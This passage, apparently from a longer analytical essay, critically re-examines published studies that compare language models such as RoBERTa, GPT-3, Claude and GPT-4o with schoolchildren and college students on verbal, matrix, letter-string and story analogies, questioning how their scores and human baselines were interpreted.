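These three answers look less reasonable by the method that English for Everyone teaches, which is to write a "bridge sentence" stating how the first two words are related and then try each option in it. A sick person lacks health, and a scared person lacks courage, but a sad person doesn't lack emotion. A shield protects and a vehicle transports, but a song doesn't sing. "Beautiful" is a stronger word than "pretty", as "terrible" is stronger than "bad", but "brave" is no stronger than "valiant". In each case RoBERTa's choice is loosely related to the given pair, but the official answer fits the relation better. So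 the answer key seems sound here, and the mistakes are what we'd expect from a solver that detects a general resemblance between pairs without identifying the exact relation.

Six items are too few to show that RoBERTa generally makes this kind of mistake. We also can't tell whether fourth-graders make the same mistakes, because nobody has recorded which wrong answers they choose on these sheets.

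### Hiding half of the answer

Ushio and colleagues hid one word of every option to find out how well a model could do without seeing the whole answer. With the first word hidden, an option for the poor:money item becomes "poor is to money as [blank] is to energy". A solver then can't check how the option's two words are related, and can only judge whether "energy" goes well with "poor" and "money".

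RoBERTa still got 37.7 per cent of the Unit 2 items right with the first word hidden, and 37.3 per cent with the second word hidden. Chance is about 24 per cent, so the remaining word is often enough to identify the answer. Ushio and colleagues infer that the words in the right answer tend to be more similar to the given words than the words in the wrong answers are.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose RoBERTa really solved some of the items and guessed blindly on the rest. It would have to solve 45 per cent of them to reach its score of 58.3. If it got 37.7 per cent of the rest right from single words instead, it would have to solve only 33 per cent:

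0.33 + 0.67 × 0.377 = 0.58

This assumes that the items it solved were no easier to get from single words than the others. The experiment also doesn't establish that RoBERTa relied on single words when it was given both. It does limit how much a right answer counts as evidence, and the same limit would apply to a pupil's answer.

The experiment also suggests that single words don't fully explain the scores, because seeing the whole option added about 20 points. Johnson and colleagues cite the study in their introduction as evidence that language models "largely rely on semantic similarity" between the terms of an analogy. That reading is possible, but the numbers don't justify the word "largely".

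### "4th to 10th graders"

Later in the same paper, Johnson and colleagues cite the study for nearly the opposite point. They write that recent research has found that models solve verbal analogies about as accurately as people. Their first examples are GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which they say "generally perform well on analogies designed for 4th to 10th graders".

The description "designed for 4th to 10th graders" gets the grades wrong, since Unit 2 runs from grade 4 to grade 12 and Unit 4 goes up to the level of graduate admissions. More importantly, the best scores on these units were 58 per cent for RoBERTa and about 51 for GPT-2, which are well above chance but would not be good marks in most schools. Both models did much better on two other tests in the study, where RoBERTa got as much as 93.6 and 80.5 per cent. However, researchers built those tests for word embeddings, with relations such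 as countries and their capitals or singulars and plurals, so the description can't refer to them.

The phrase "designed for" is accurate, because publishers do design worksheets for particular grades. But offering the result as an example of similar accuracy to people treats the grade label as if it were a score, when no child ever got it. Other readers took the study differently. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* cites it for the finding that analogies made for humans were much harder for models than the other two tests, with the better models below 60 per cent. VentureBeat titled its article *For language models analogies are a tough nut to crack study shows*. Ushio and colleagues' own conclusion is closer to these two summaries. They concluded that the models had some ability to recognise analogies but had trouble when the relations were abstract or complex.

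*AnalogyKB* (2023), which presents a collection of over a million word pairs for training models on analogies, reports human scores of 87.50 per cent on Unit 2 and 66.66 per cent on Unit 4, but its discussion of the results does not identify the people tested. The Unit 2 score can't be one person's result on all 252 items, because that would mean 220.5 correct answers. The scores may come from the two sets that Ushio and colleagues used for tuning, which have 24 and 48 items, since they would fit 21 out of 24 and 32 out of 48. If so, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points. Neither score is broken down by grade.

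Taken at face value, these figures put RoBERTa's 2021 scores 29 points below people on Unit 2 and nine points below on Unit 4, which is far from similar accuracy. *AnalogyKB* reports that the same RoBERTa model reached 87.28 per cent on Unit 2 and 76.15 per cent on Unit 4 after training on 10,000 analogies from the collection and then on items from the tests. The paper describes this as approaching human-level performance, but the Unit 4 score would be well above the human figure, if that figure is reliable.

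The scores after training show that a model of RoBERTa's size and design can get above 58 per cent. They don't show how much of the difference came from ability the model already had in 2021, which a better way of asking could have revealed, and how much came from the training. ChatGPT, which had no such training, got 53.07 per cent on Unit 2 when it saw two solved examples and 68.94 per cent when it also wrote out its reasoning. Current models are far stronger and would very likely do better still, but without pupils' results on these items, their scores could not be compared with those of a school grade either. Johnson and colleagues could make that comparison because they had the answers of thousands of Dutch schoolchildren.

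## Dutch schoolchildren and eight models on the same verbal analogies

Johnson and colleagues compared eight language models with 14,006 children aged seven to 12, who had solved the same analogies in Dutch on a learning platform. Five of the models scored about as well as the 12-year-olds. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) outscored every age group and came close to adults. The models also got many items right without seeing the first two terms, A and B, and the researchers concluded that models "rely heavily on association like young children do". That conclusion is less well supported than the scores, because adults did about as well as the best models when neither saw A and B.

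### The game and its players

The platform, Prowise Learn, offers practice games to Dutch primary schools. One game shows an analogy such as lawyer:defending::teacher:? with five possible answers, of which "educating" is right. All five answers are related to the third term, here "teacher", so a child can't easily find the right one just by picking a word associated with teachers. That strategy is much more likely to work on school worksheets.

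The researchers took 872 analogies from the platform's database in June 2021, along with the results of children who had solved at least 20 items and had played since the previous September. The children's average age was 10.7, with a standard deviation of just over a year, so few can have been as young as seven. Two raters checked the items with extreme difficulty ratings and removed 17 with faults such as a second correct answer. Nobody checked the other items, so a few of the remaining 855 may still be faulty.

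For an adult comparison, the researchers recruited 120 Dutch speakers online. Each solved 30 of the analogies, so about four adults answered each item. The researchers then excluded one person who did not rule out having used AI and three who got fewer than half the items right. Excluding the low scorers raises the adult average by only about a point.

### How the platform rates a child

Prowise Learn picks items to suit each child. It treats every answer as a match between the child and the item, and rates both with a version of the Elo system from chess. The child has an ability rating θ and the item has a difficulty rating β. In the basic version, the probability that the child answers correctly is

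P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

A child whose rating equals the item's has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a child rated 1.1 points higher than the item has a 75 per cent chance.

After each answer, the system adjusts the ratings. Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system*, give the rule for the child:

new θ = old θ + K × (score − expected score)

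The item's rating moves the other way. K scales the change. Suppose K is 0.2, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A child with a 75 per cent chance of answering correctly then gains 0.05 for a right answer and loses 0.15 for a wrong one. If the rating is accurate, the gains and losses cancel out over time.

The platform's real scores also depend on speed. Under a rule that dates from 2019, a right answer earns points in proportion to the time left, and a wrong one loses a fixed amount, usually a tenth of the maximum score. A slow, careful child therefore gets a lower rating than a quick one who is equally accurate, whereas the models had no time limit.

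Before each game, the child chooses an easy, moderate or difficult setting, and the system looks for items that the child has a 90, 75 or 60 per cent chance of getting right.

### What an age-group average means here

Because of this, the raw percentage of right answers can't be used to compare ages. A 7-year-old on easy items and a 12-year-old on hard ones will both get about three-quarters right. *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems* (Pelanek, 2016) demonstrated the problem with simulated students. When the system matched items to ability, the share of right answers poorly reflected how hard the items were, and adding more students didn't help. Elo ratings worked nearly as well as a standard statistical method that takes far more computing.

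Johnson and colleagues report average scores for each age, ranging from 10 to 55 per cent, all on subsets of the items. The platform is designed for a much higher success rate, so these are almost certainly not raw percentages. More likely, the researchers put the children's and items' ratings into the formula and averaged the resulting probabilities, though they do not spell out this step. If so, the figure for seven-year-olds is largely a prediction about items that the platform would rarely have shown them.

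The formula also ignores guessing. On a very hard item, it gives a probability close to zero, but a child who guesses among five options will be right 20 per cent of the time. Pelanek gives a version for multiple-choice items with k options:

P = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

With five options, a child at 44 per cent on the basic formula would be at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.44, or 55 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, since the ratings themselves would change if the platform used the second formula. Vermeiren and colleagues also describe a question-mark button that let children avoid guessing when they didn't know the answer, whereas the models were told to choose one of the five options. The children's averages are therefore probably several points too low for a fair comparison with models.

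*Keeping Elo alive* (2025) reports another weakness of Elo ratings. In simulations, they spread out artificially over time when the system used them to pick items and updated the ratings of both people and items. This would exaggerate the differences between age groups.

The top three models lead by far too much for these problems to explain. The problems matter more for the five models near the 12-year-olds. On the subsets, children gain roughly four to eight points with each year of age, so a ten-point error in the baseline would change a model's age equivalent by more than a year.

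### The scores

The table gives each model's score on the full analogies, then its results in a control, described below, where it saw only C and the answer options. The last two columns cover only the items the model got wrong in that control.

| Model | Items | Correct (%) | Correct from C only (%) | Items left | Model on those (%) | 12-year-olds on those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 855 | 86 | 60 | 343 | 80 | 44 |
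| GPT-4o | 855 | 85 | 58 | 359 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini | 855 | 84 | 62 | 321 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 855 | 67 | 49 | 435 | 54 | 49 |
| XLM-V | 622 | 59 | 28 | 447 | 51 | 55 |
| Command-R | 855 | 57 | 42 | 494 | 50 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 680 | 56 | 29 | 484 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 855 | 55 | 31 | – | – | – |

Aya and Command-R are open models from the company Cohere. RobBERT is a Dutch model based on RoBERTa, and XLM-V is a similar model trained on 116 languages. The last three cells for GPT-3 are blank because the published number of items left, 359, can't be right. GPT-3's score of 31 per cent would leave about 590. GPT-4o's number is also 359, so the GPT-3 figure may be a copying error.

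With 855 items, the margin of error is two or three points, so the top three models are level with one another and well ahead of the rest. The scores of the two masked models, RobBERT and XLM-V, are not strictly comparable with the others' scores because these models answered fewer items. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues explain that they had to leave out items with words missing from XLM-V's vocabulary. Those words are probably rarer, and the items may well be harder. If we count every missing item as a guess, with a 20 per cent chance of success, both masked models drop to 48 or 49 per cent.

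XLM-V's score also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 51 to 59 per cent across the five Dutch versions of "A is to B as C is to D" that the researchers tried in the preprint. That range is about as large as the difference in scores between children one school year apart.

### Hiding A and B

To test how well a model could do by association alone, the researchers used a C-only prompt, which shows "chicken is to …" and the five options but omits the horse and the stable. Ushio and colleagues' hidden-word test had a similar purpose, but it showed the given pair and hid part of the answer.

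The models got between 28 and 62 per cent right from C alone, partly by guessing. A solver that knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses the rest will score s + 0.2 × (1 − s). Claude's score of 60 per cent gives an s of 50 per cent, but XLM-V's 28 per cent gives only 10 per cent. Roughly 110 of the 175 or so items that XLM-V got right could therefore have been luck. The two masked models could do very little with C alone.

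The adults also took 30 items each in the C-only format and got 57 per cent right, so people can often find the right answer even when A and B are hidden. Few people would conclude from this that adults solve analogies by association, since adults are the usual example of people who map relations.

One item in the paper shows how that could happen. It reads "tripping is to falling as picking up is to", with the options clean, junk, mess, room and thrift store. The answer is presumably "clean", because falling results from tripping and a clean room results from picking things up. Someone who sees only "picking up" might notice that "clean" is the only option that isn't a thing or a place. They might also guess that the item is about actions and results, which would be a kind of relational reasoning. Simple association would more likely lead to "mess" or "junk".

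Models can often answer other multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what 12 reasoning models wrote while doing this. Some answers came from shallow cues, such as picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen, and others from recalling facts or ruling options out. A right answer to the C-only prompt could come from any of these strategies, so attributing it to association assumes what the experiment was meant to test.

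Johnson and colleagues also report that 49 to 71 per cent of the items solved from C alone were the same for models and adults. This may not be a strong resemblance, because we'd expect about 57 per cent by chance if the figure is the share of items a model solved from C alone that adults also got right.

### Claude's 343 items

The researchers then removed the items that each model had solved from C alone and calculated its score on the rest. For Claude, this left 343 items after 512 were removed. Claude had solved 80 per cent of the 343 (about 274) when it saw the whole analogy. The 12-year-olds averaged 44 per cent on the same items.

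Those 274 items are the study's best evidence that a model uses A and B. Claude had answered all 343 incorrectly from C alone. If it ignored A and B, it would mostly repeat its wrong answers and score close to zero, or perhaps 20 per cent if it guessed afresh each time. It scored 80 per cent, so seeing A and B usually turned a wrong answer into a right one. The same argument applies to the weaker models, since even Command-R solved half of its remaining items.

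Claude got about 735 of the 855 full analogies right, including 274 of the 343 that the filter kept, so it must have solved about 461 of the 512 that the filter removed. That means it solved about 90 per cent of the items it could answer from C and 80 per cent of those it couldn't, a difference of only ten points.

For the 461 items, Claude may have used C alone, or it may have mapped the relation and arrived at an answer that it could also have reached from C alone. The experiment can't show which. Johnson and colleagues write that word association "can explain most of their success" for the models that write their answers. This holds for Claude, since 461 is 63 per cent of 735, but only as a statement about what is possible.

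The 274 items also do not prove that Claude maps relations, because A and B could help in cruder ways. A stable resembles a chicken coop more than it resembles an egg, so a solver could choose the option most like B without considering how the horse and the stable are related. The C-only prompt does not test for this shortcut.

### Why scores fall after filtering

Johnson and colleagues write that the picture "changes" once they control for association. All seven models with usable figures scored 5 to 13 points lower on their remaining items. We should expect a drop even from a solver that always maps relations, because some items are easier for everybody, and a filter that removes items a model got right will remove more of the easy ones.

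The children's scores show that Claude's filter left a harder test. Johnson and colleagues place the 12-year-olds at about the level of the five weaker models, which scored 55 to 67 per cent. On the items left after the filter, the 12-year-olds averaged 44 per cent, a drop of at least about 11 points, while Claude dropped six. The filter used only Claude's answers, so it can't have removed items because children solved them by association.

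The filter also removes different items for each model, so the models' filtered scores are hard to compare. Gemini solved the most items from C and so has the fewest left. The 12-year-olds found its set the hardest, averaging 40 per cent, compared with 55 per cent on XLM-V's much larger set. Because Gemini scored 73 per cent on a harder set than the one on which XLM-V scored 51 per cent, the gap between the two models is probably larger than 22 points.

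On several of these sets, the seven- and eight-year-olds scored below the chance level of 20 per cent. Johnson and colleagues think this is because young children rely on association, which would lead them to choose the distractors. That may be right, and it would fit the eye-tracking results from younger children. But averages can also fall below 20 per cent if the formula that produces them makes no allowance for guessing, or if children press the question-mark button.

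### Could ignore, or does ignore?

Researchers who study other language tasks have had the same argument. In natural language inference, a model gets a premise and must label a second sentence, the hypothesis, as following from it, contradicting it or neither. Models trained to do this often get the answer right from the hypothesis alone, and many researchers took this to mean that models don't reason about the premise.

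Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested that inference. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypothesis scored 70 per cent on a standard set, and one that saw both the premise and the hypothesis scored 91. They took items that a model could get right from the hypothesis alone and rewrote the premise so that a different answer became correct. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one has her sitting on it in the Sahara. The model that saw both sentences got between 76 and 90 per cent right on five of the six kinds of rewrite on this set, and 42 per cent on the sixth. They concluded that success on part of the input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't prove it.

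*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data. So we can't infer from either paper whether models do this on analogies. Johnson and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would keep "chicken" and the five options but change horse:stable to horse:foal, so that the correct answer changes from the coop to the chick. A solver that relied only on "chicken" would give the same answer both times.

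### The stronger claim of 2023

The preprint covered six older or smaller models. GPT-3 and XLM-V did best, scoring slightly above 11-year-olds. When given only the C term, GPT-3 still solved 33 per cent of the items and XLM-V 28 per cent. The researchers took this and two further experiments as evidence "against emerging analogical reasoning based on relational mapping".

In further experiments, the researchers swapped B and C, so key:keyboard::page:book became key:page::keyboard:book, which is still a valid analogy. The original distractors were associated with "page", so they were no longer tempting now that the third term was "keyboard". GPT-3 scored 50 per cent on the swapped items and XLM-V scored 49 per cent, both slightly lower than on the originals.

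The researchers then chose 34 items that both models had solved in both orders but not from C alone, and wrote new distractors associated with the new third word. For "keyboard", these were computer, typing, pc and piano. GPT-3 now got 38 per cent right and XLM-V 29 per cent. Both models had solved all these items before, so the new distractors drew them away from the right answer. This is better evidence of association than the C-only scores.

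Its weakness is that the researchers removed any item a model could solve from the third word alone, which would leave mostly items where association points to a wrong answer. With only 34 items, the margin of error is about 16 points, so XLM-V's score can't be distinguished from guessing and GPT-3's barely can. No children or adults took the new version, and distractors like these might have misled them too. The 2025 paper does not include the swapped items.

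In a footnote to the preprint, the researchers also say they left out GPT-4 because they suspected contamination. It had solved more than 70 per cent of the items from C alone, and they had already tested the same items several times on earlier OpenAI models. At the time they had no adult scores for comparison. The adults' 57 per cent suggests that a solver could get much of the way to GPT-4's score without having seen the items before, though 70 per cent would still be suspiciously high.

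By 2025, the researchers had stronger models and the adult sample, and they drew a more cautious conclusion. They still wrote that models rely heavily on association, but added that association doesn't fully explain the scores and that models can solve analogies when it doesn't help.

### What makes an item hard

We can also compare solvers by checking whether the same items are hard for them. Johnson and colleagues used word embeddings to measure how strongly the distractors competed with the right answer, based on how similar each option was to C. They also used embeddings to measure the semantic distance between the two halves of the analogy, which is small for bowl:dish and spoon:silverware and large for wrench:tool and sad:mood.

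Children did worse when the distractors were closer to C than the right answer was, and when the two halves of the analogy were further apart. The researchers report both effects for every model except Claude, which showed neither. But Gemini's results are doubtful. Its test statistics run into the hundreds and thousands, which 855 answers could hardly produce, so the statistical model probably failed to fit. Of the top three models, then, only GPT-4o has credible effects.

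After filtering, GPT-4o still did worse on distant analogies, but distractors no longer clearly affected its results. They still affected four of the weaker models, Aya, Command-R, GPT-3 and RobBERT. This is reasonable evidence that association interferes in these four models even when it doesn't supply the answer.

Adults also find analogies harder when the distractors are tempting or the two halves are far apart, so this pattern isn't evidence that the models resemble children in particular. The type of relation might have been more informative. Children, like adults, found part-whole and similar relations (gate:city::door:house) easier than causal ones (falling:broken::heating:hot). Most of the models showed no clear effect of relation type, and GPT-3 did best on a third kind, in which one word names a category the other belongs to.

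### Who makes the same mistakes?

If models solved analogies as children do, we'd expect them to choose the same wrong answers. For each item that a model got wrong, Johnson and colleagues compared its choice with the distractor that most children chose. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models agreed with one another more than with the children, especially when the models were of the same type. The two masked models made similar mistakes, but these had little in common with the mistakes of the models that write their answers. The adults' mistakes did not match the children's either.

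The preprint had described much the same evidence differently. GPT-3 chose the children's favourite distractor 39 per cent of the time and XLM-V 33 per cent, which the researchers called a clear overlap. For pencil:pencil case::sweater:?, the children and the models tended to choose "pants" instead of "closet". But with four distractors, random choice would match the children 25 per cent of the time. On that assumption, kappa is (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.19, for GPT-3, and 0.11 for XLM-V. Both values are low, so the 2025 description is better.

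Gemini and GPT-4o made mistakes somewhat like those of the adults, while Claude did not. If this held up, it would place two of the strongest models closer to adults than to children, but only about four adults saw each item. If they got around 85 per cent right, as the top models did, four adults would give on average 0.6 wrong answers per item between them. Even on harder items, the adults' "most common" mistake would often be one person's answer. Johnson and colleagues call these data preliminary and say they need a larger sample.

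Researchers can also sort mistakes by kind, which can show more about how a solver went wrong. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*, using analogies made of small coloured grids. Visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, the youngest aged three, saw one grid change into another and had to change a third in the same way. The models received the grids as numbers. On the easier set, 26 models averaged 33 per cent correct, between the three- to five-year-olds (17 per cent) and the six- to eight-year-olds (50 per cent).

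The average model scored about as well as a child of five or six, and both the models and the young children often copied one of the grids they had seen. But the models also merged the grids, for example by colouring every square that had a colour in any of the three, which people did much less often. People more often had the right idea but made a mistake in applying it, such as moving a square too far. The best models in the study, from OpenAI's GPT series, rarely copied, so the resemblance to young children came mainly from weaker models.

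## GPT-3 and college students on four kinds of analogy

Webb and colleagues, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy, three more than Johnson and colleagues used. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results in 2023. GPT-3 did better than the average student on digit matrices and letter strings, about as well as people on verbal analogies, and worse on stories. GPT-3 and the students also tended to have trouble with the same types of problem. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-3 may solve analogies somewhat as people do, but the evidence for that inference is much weaker than the evidence for the scores.

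Their GPT-3 was text-davinci-003, a later version than the one OpenAI had tested on the SAT items. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 further to follow instructions, partly with human feedback.

### Digit matrices

The matrices come in 32 types. In the simplest, each cell holds one digit and the matrix follows one rule. If the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, the digits go up by two across each row and the answer is 9. Other types combine two or three rules. There are also logic problems. In some, the middle cell of each row contains every digit from the cells on either side. In one of these, the last row has a 9 on the left and a 9 and an 8 in the middle, so the 8 must come from the blank cell on the right.

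Forty UCLA undergraduates each solved one problem of every type, after reading instructions and seeing one easy example. They wrote their own answer first and then chose from eight options. The researchers excluded three more students who got almost everything wrong and seemed to be answering at random. GPT-3 received 40 problems of each type, with no instructions or examples.

Webb and colleagues report the comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a student who gets 75 per cent right has odds of 3. The odds ratio is the model's odds divided by the students'. When GPT-3 had to produce the answer, the ratio was 1.88. If the students had averaged 75 per cent, GPT-3's odds would be 3 × 1.88, or 5.64, which is equivalent to 85 per cent right. When it had to choose from the options, the ratio was 6.27, which would put GPT-3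 at 95 per cent for the same student average. The lead in percentage points depends on the students' score. If they had averaged 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.88 would put GPT-3 at 65 per cent, a lead of 15 points instead of ten.

The procedure may explain part of GPT-3's larger lead on multiple choice. The students had just written down their own answer, and those who got it wrong would probably look for it among the options. They would often find it, because the researchers made many of the wrong options by copying a cell from the problem or changing a digit. GPT-3 had no earlier answer to influence its choice, since the researchers determined that choice by comparing the options' average log probabilities.

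GPT-3 scored higher than the average student on one-rule, two-rule, three-rule and logic matrix problems. But some students did better than GPT-3, and the best student solved every problem.

GPT-3's lead also depends on the position of the blank. The blank is always in the bottom right-hand corner, so the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what GPT-3 was built to predict. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the blank in a random position. People did as well as before, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Replacing the digits with other symbols had little effect on people or the models.

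### Letter strings

In the easiest letter-string problems, the solver applies the same change to a new run of letters. Harder ones add what the researchers call generalizations, which are differences between the original string and the new one that the solver has to account for. If abcd changes to abce and the new string is iijjkkll, the solver has to treat each pair of letters as one and answer iijjkkmm. Some problems have up to three generalizations. A few use words, so that if abc changes to abd, "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot".

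Fifty-seven UCLA undergraduates each attempted 28 problems, four of which used words. On the other 24, GPT-3 did better than the average student, with an odds ratio of 1.76. Webb and colleagues say this lead came mainly from the problems with no generalizations, which were the easiest quarter. They report the same ratio for those problems alone, but the overall ratio should be smaller if most of the lead came from them. The overall figure may describe only the easiest problems, which can happen when a regression lets the effect of difficulty differ between GPT-3 and the students.

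According to the paper, each added generalization multiplied GPT-3's odds by 0.51 and the students' by 0.66, so the ratio of GPT-3's odds to the students' was multiplied by about 0.77 each time. Starting from 1.76, that ratio would be about 1.4 with one generalization, 1.05 with two and 0.8 with three. On this rough estimate, the students had caught up by the second generalization and were slightly ahead by the third.

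Even GPT-3's lead on easy problems may depend on which people took the test. Lewis and Mitchell gave the same kinds of problem to people recruited online, who scored higher than the UCLA students on problems without generalizations and about the same on the rest. The students had taken part for course credit. The online participants were paid $7 and knew they would lose it if they failed two attention checks. This may have made them more careful, but they could also have differed from the students in other ways. GPT-3 scored about the same as before, and the newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly lower.

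GPT-3's scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. They were lower without the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" and when the problem was written as a full sentence. They stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average, but the students saw only one format, so nobody knows how much other formats would have changed their scores. Critics including Lewis and Mitchell also changed the order of the alphabet, which led to a longer dispute.

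### Verbal analogies

For four-term analogies, the researchers used four existing problem sets with available human results. The main one, the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test, has 80 problems with two options each. One problem is love:hate::rich:?, with the options "poor" and "wealthy". Both options go with "rich", so the solver has to notice that love and hate are opposites. Another is vegetable:cabbage::insect:?, with the options "beetle" and "frog". This one is easy to solve without the first pair because a frog is not an insect.

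GPT-3 did at least as well as the 57 people who had taken this test for a 2019 study. It's not clear who they were, because the paper describes them as UCLA undergraduates in one place and as workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in another. With 80 problems, a score of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

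GPT-3 also matched or beat 20 Yale undergraduates on 200 problems from a 1980 study, and it scored above the estimated SAT average of 57 per cent. It scored slightly below people on the fourth set, which comes from *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy* (Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues, 2022). That study tested 241 students at Wayne State University in Detroit, who first did 12 practice problems with the right answers shown and then had to answer as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. GPT-3 had no practice problems and no time pressure. Practice would raise the students' scores and hurrying would lower them, so it's unclear whether the different conditions favored GPT-3 or the students.

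### Stories

People did clearly better than GPT-3 on the stories. In one of the 18 source stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realizes that the hunter wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then reads two more stories and picks the better analogy. In one, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, realizes that its neighbor wants its computers and offers to sell it some, and the neighbor promises not to attack again. In the other, the country first sells its neighbor a computer in return for a promise of peace, but the neighbor attacks anyway. The two stories have similar events, but only the first has the same causes and effects as the hawk story.

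This is a "far" analogy because it replaces birds with countries. In a "near" version, an eagle replaces the hawk. Fifty-four UCLA undergraduates each judged nine near and nine far analogies. GPT-3 judged every near and far version once with the two answer stories in each order, making 72 judgments.

The odds ratio was 0.37, in the students' favor. The paper plots the scores without stating them, but its p-values are consistent with GPT-3 getting 27 of 36 near analogies right (75 per cent) and 24 of 36 far ones (67 per cent). These counts and the odds ratio imply that the students got about 87 per cent right. Fifteen of the 54 students got every story right.

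The students' lead over GPT-3 is solid, but the evidence that GPT-3 is worse at far analogies than at near ones is weak. Webb and colleagues conclude that it had particular difficulty with far analogies because its score on them was not significantly above 50 per cent, while its score on near ones was. But the two scores differ by only three answers, a difference chance could easily produce.

The researchers also gave the stories to GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website. It was nearly perfect on near analogies. On far analogies, the reported p-value fits a score of 27 out of 36, three more than GPT-3's. The claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-4 did even better is based only on this test, because the researchers did not yet have the access they needed to run the others. Lewis and Mitchell later found that the GPT models' answers depended strongly on which story came first, whereas people's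 did not.

The researchers also tested informally whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem. In one problem, a doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays that would also harm the healthy tissue around it. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different sides. GPT-3 found this solution only after reading a story about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the researchers added two unrelated stories, GPT-3 missed the solution until they told it to consider the earlier stories. People behave similarly in this experiment. However, GPT-3 could identify the original study, including its journal and year. It did much worse on a children's problem, which was to use objects such as a cane and a cardboard tube to move gumballs into a bowl that is out of reach. GPT-3 could match the parts of this problem to those of a story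 that helps children solve it, but its solutions made no mechanical sense.

### One model and many students

The table shows how much evidence each comparison rests on. An odds ratio above 1 means that GPT-3 did better.

| Test | People | Answers per person | Answers from GPT-3 | Odds ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices, producing | 40 | 32 | 1,280 | 1.88 (1.21–2.91) |
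| Matrices, choosing | 40 | 32 | 1,280 | 6.27 (3.28–11.99) |
| Letter strings | 57 | 24 | 1,200 | 1.76 (1.34–2.31) |
| Stories | 54 | 18 | 72 | 0.37 (0.21–0.63) |

On the matrices, GPT-3 gave 1,280 answers, and 40 students together gave the same number. Because GPT-3 is a single model, its error bars show how its score might vary with different problems, while the students' error bars show how their score might vary with different students. Neither can be used to predict how another model would do.

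The regressions behind the odds ratios treat every answer as a separate data point. But answers from the same person are related, since a student who is good at matrices will get most of them right. The usual formula for how many independent answers such data are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ were 0.1, the students' 1,280 answers would be worth only about 312. Ignoring this usually makes intervals too narrow. GPT-3's lead on multiple-choice matrices is too large for this to matter much, but its lead when producing answers is less secure, because that interval already starts at 1.21.

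Another way to compare GPT-3 with college students is to count how many of them it outscored. The charts allow this for the overall scores because they show a dot for each student. This is also a better way to test the claim that a model performs at the level of a college student, since many students can still score higher than a model that beats the average.

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, repeated three of the tests with Mixtral-8x7B to see whether the results held beyond GPT-3. They confirmed the results for matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not do better than people on letter strings.

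Webb and colleagues also tested three other versions of GPT-3. One of them, code-davinci-002, which was trained on computer code, did well on matrices and letter strings but was close to guessing on verbal analogies. This undermines part of their argument. They write that GPT-3's success on the matrices is evidence of the core abilities behind analogy in general, because people who are good at one kind of analogy tend to be good at others. That correlation did not hold for code-davinci-002, which is closely related to the model in their main tests. The main model did well on verbal analogies too, but we could not have safely inferred this from its matrix results.

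### Does similar difficulty mean a similar process?

The researchers compared patterns of difficulty by correlating GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem with the students' accuracy. The correlation was 0.39 across the 32 types of matrix and 0.70 across 41 types of letter string. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse on problems with more rules and on logic problems with the digits in scrambled positions. The researchers describe GPT-3's results on the matrices as having "many of the characteristics of a human-like analogical mapping process".

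Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. That share is 15 per cent for the matrices and 49 per cent for the letter strings. Most of the variation in difficulty between types of matrix for GPT-3 was therefore unrelated to their difficulty for students. The correlations are also imprecise because there are so few types of problem. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.65 for the matrices and from 0.50 to 0.83 for the letter strings.

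Noise lowers these correlations, because each matrix type has only 40 answers from students and some letter-string types have as few as five. The true correlations are probably higher than 0.39 and 0.70.

The same features made problems harder for both students and GPT-3, but the effects on GPT-3 were much larger, which is harder to reconcile with a shared process. Scrambling the digits in logic problems multiplied the students' odds of a correct answer by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. A solver who gets 90 per cent of unscrambled problems right would drop to 82 per cent with the students' ratio and to 35 per cent with GPT-3's. Two-rule problems in which digits go up or down in steps show a similar contrast, with ratios of 0.41 for students and 0.07 for GPT-3.

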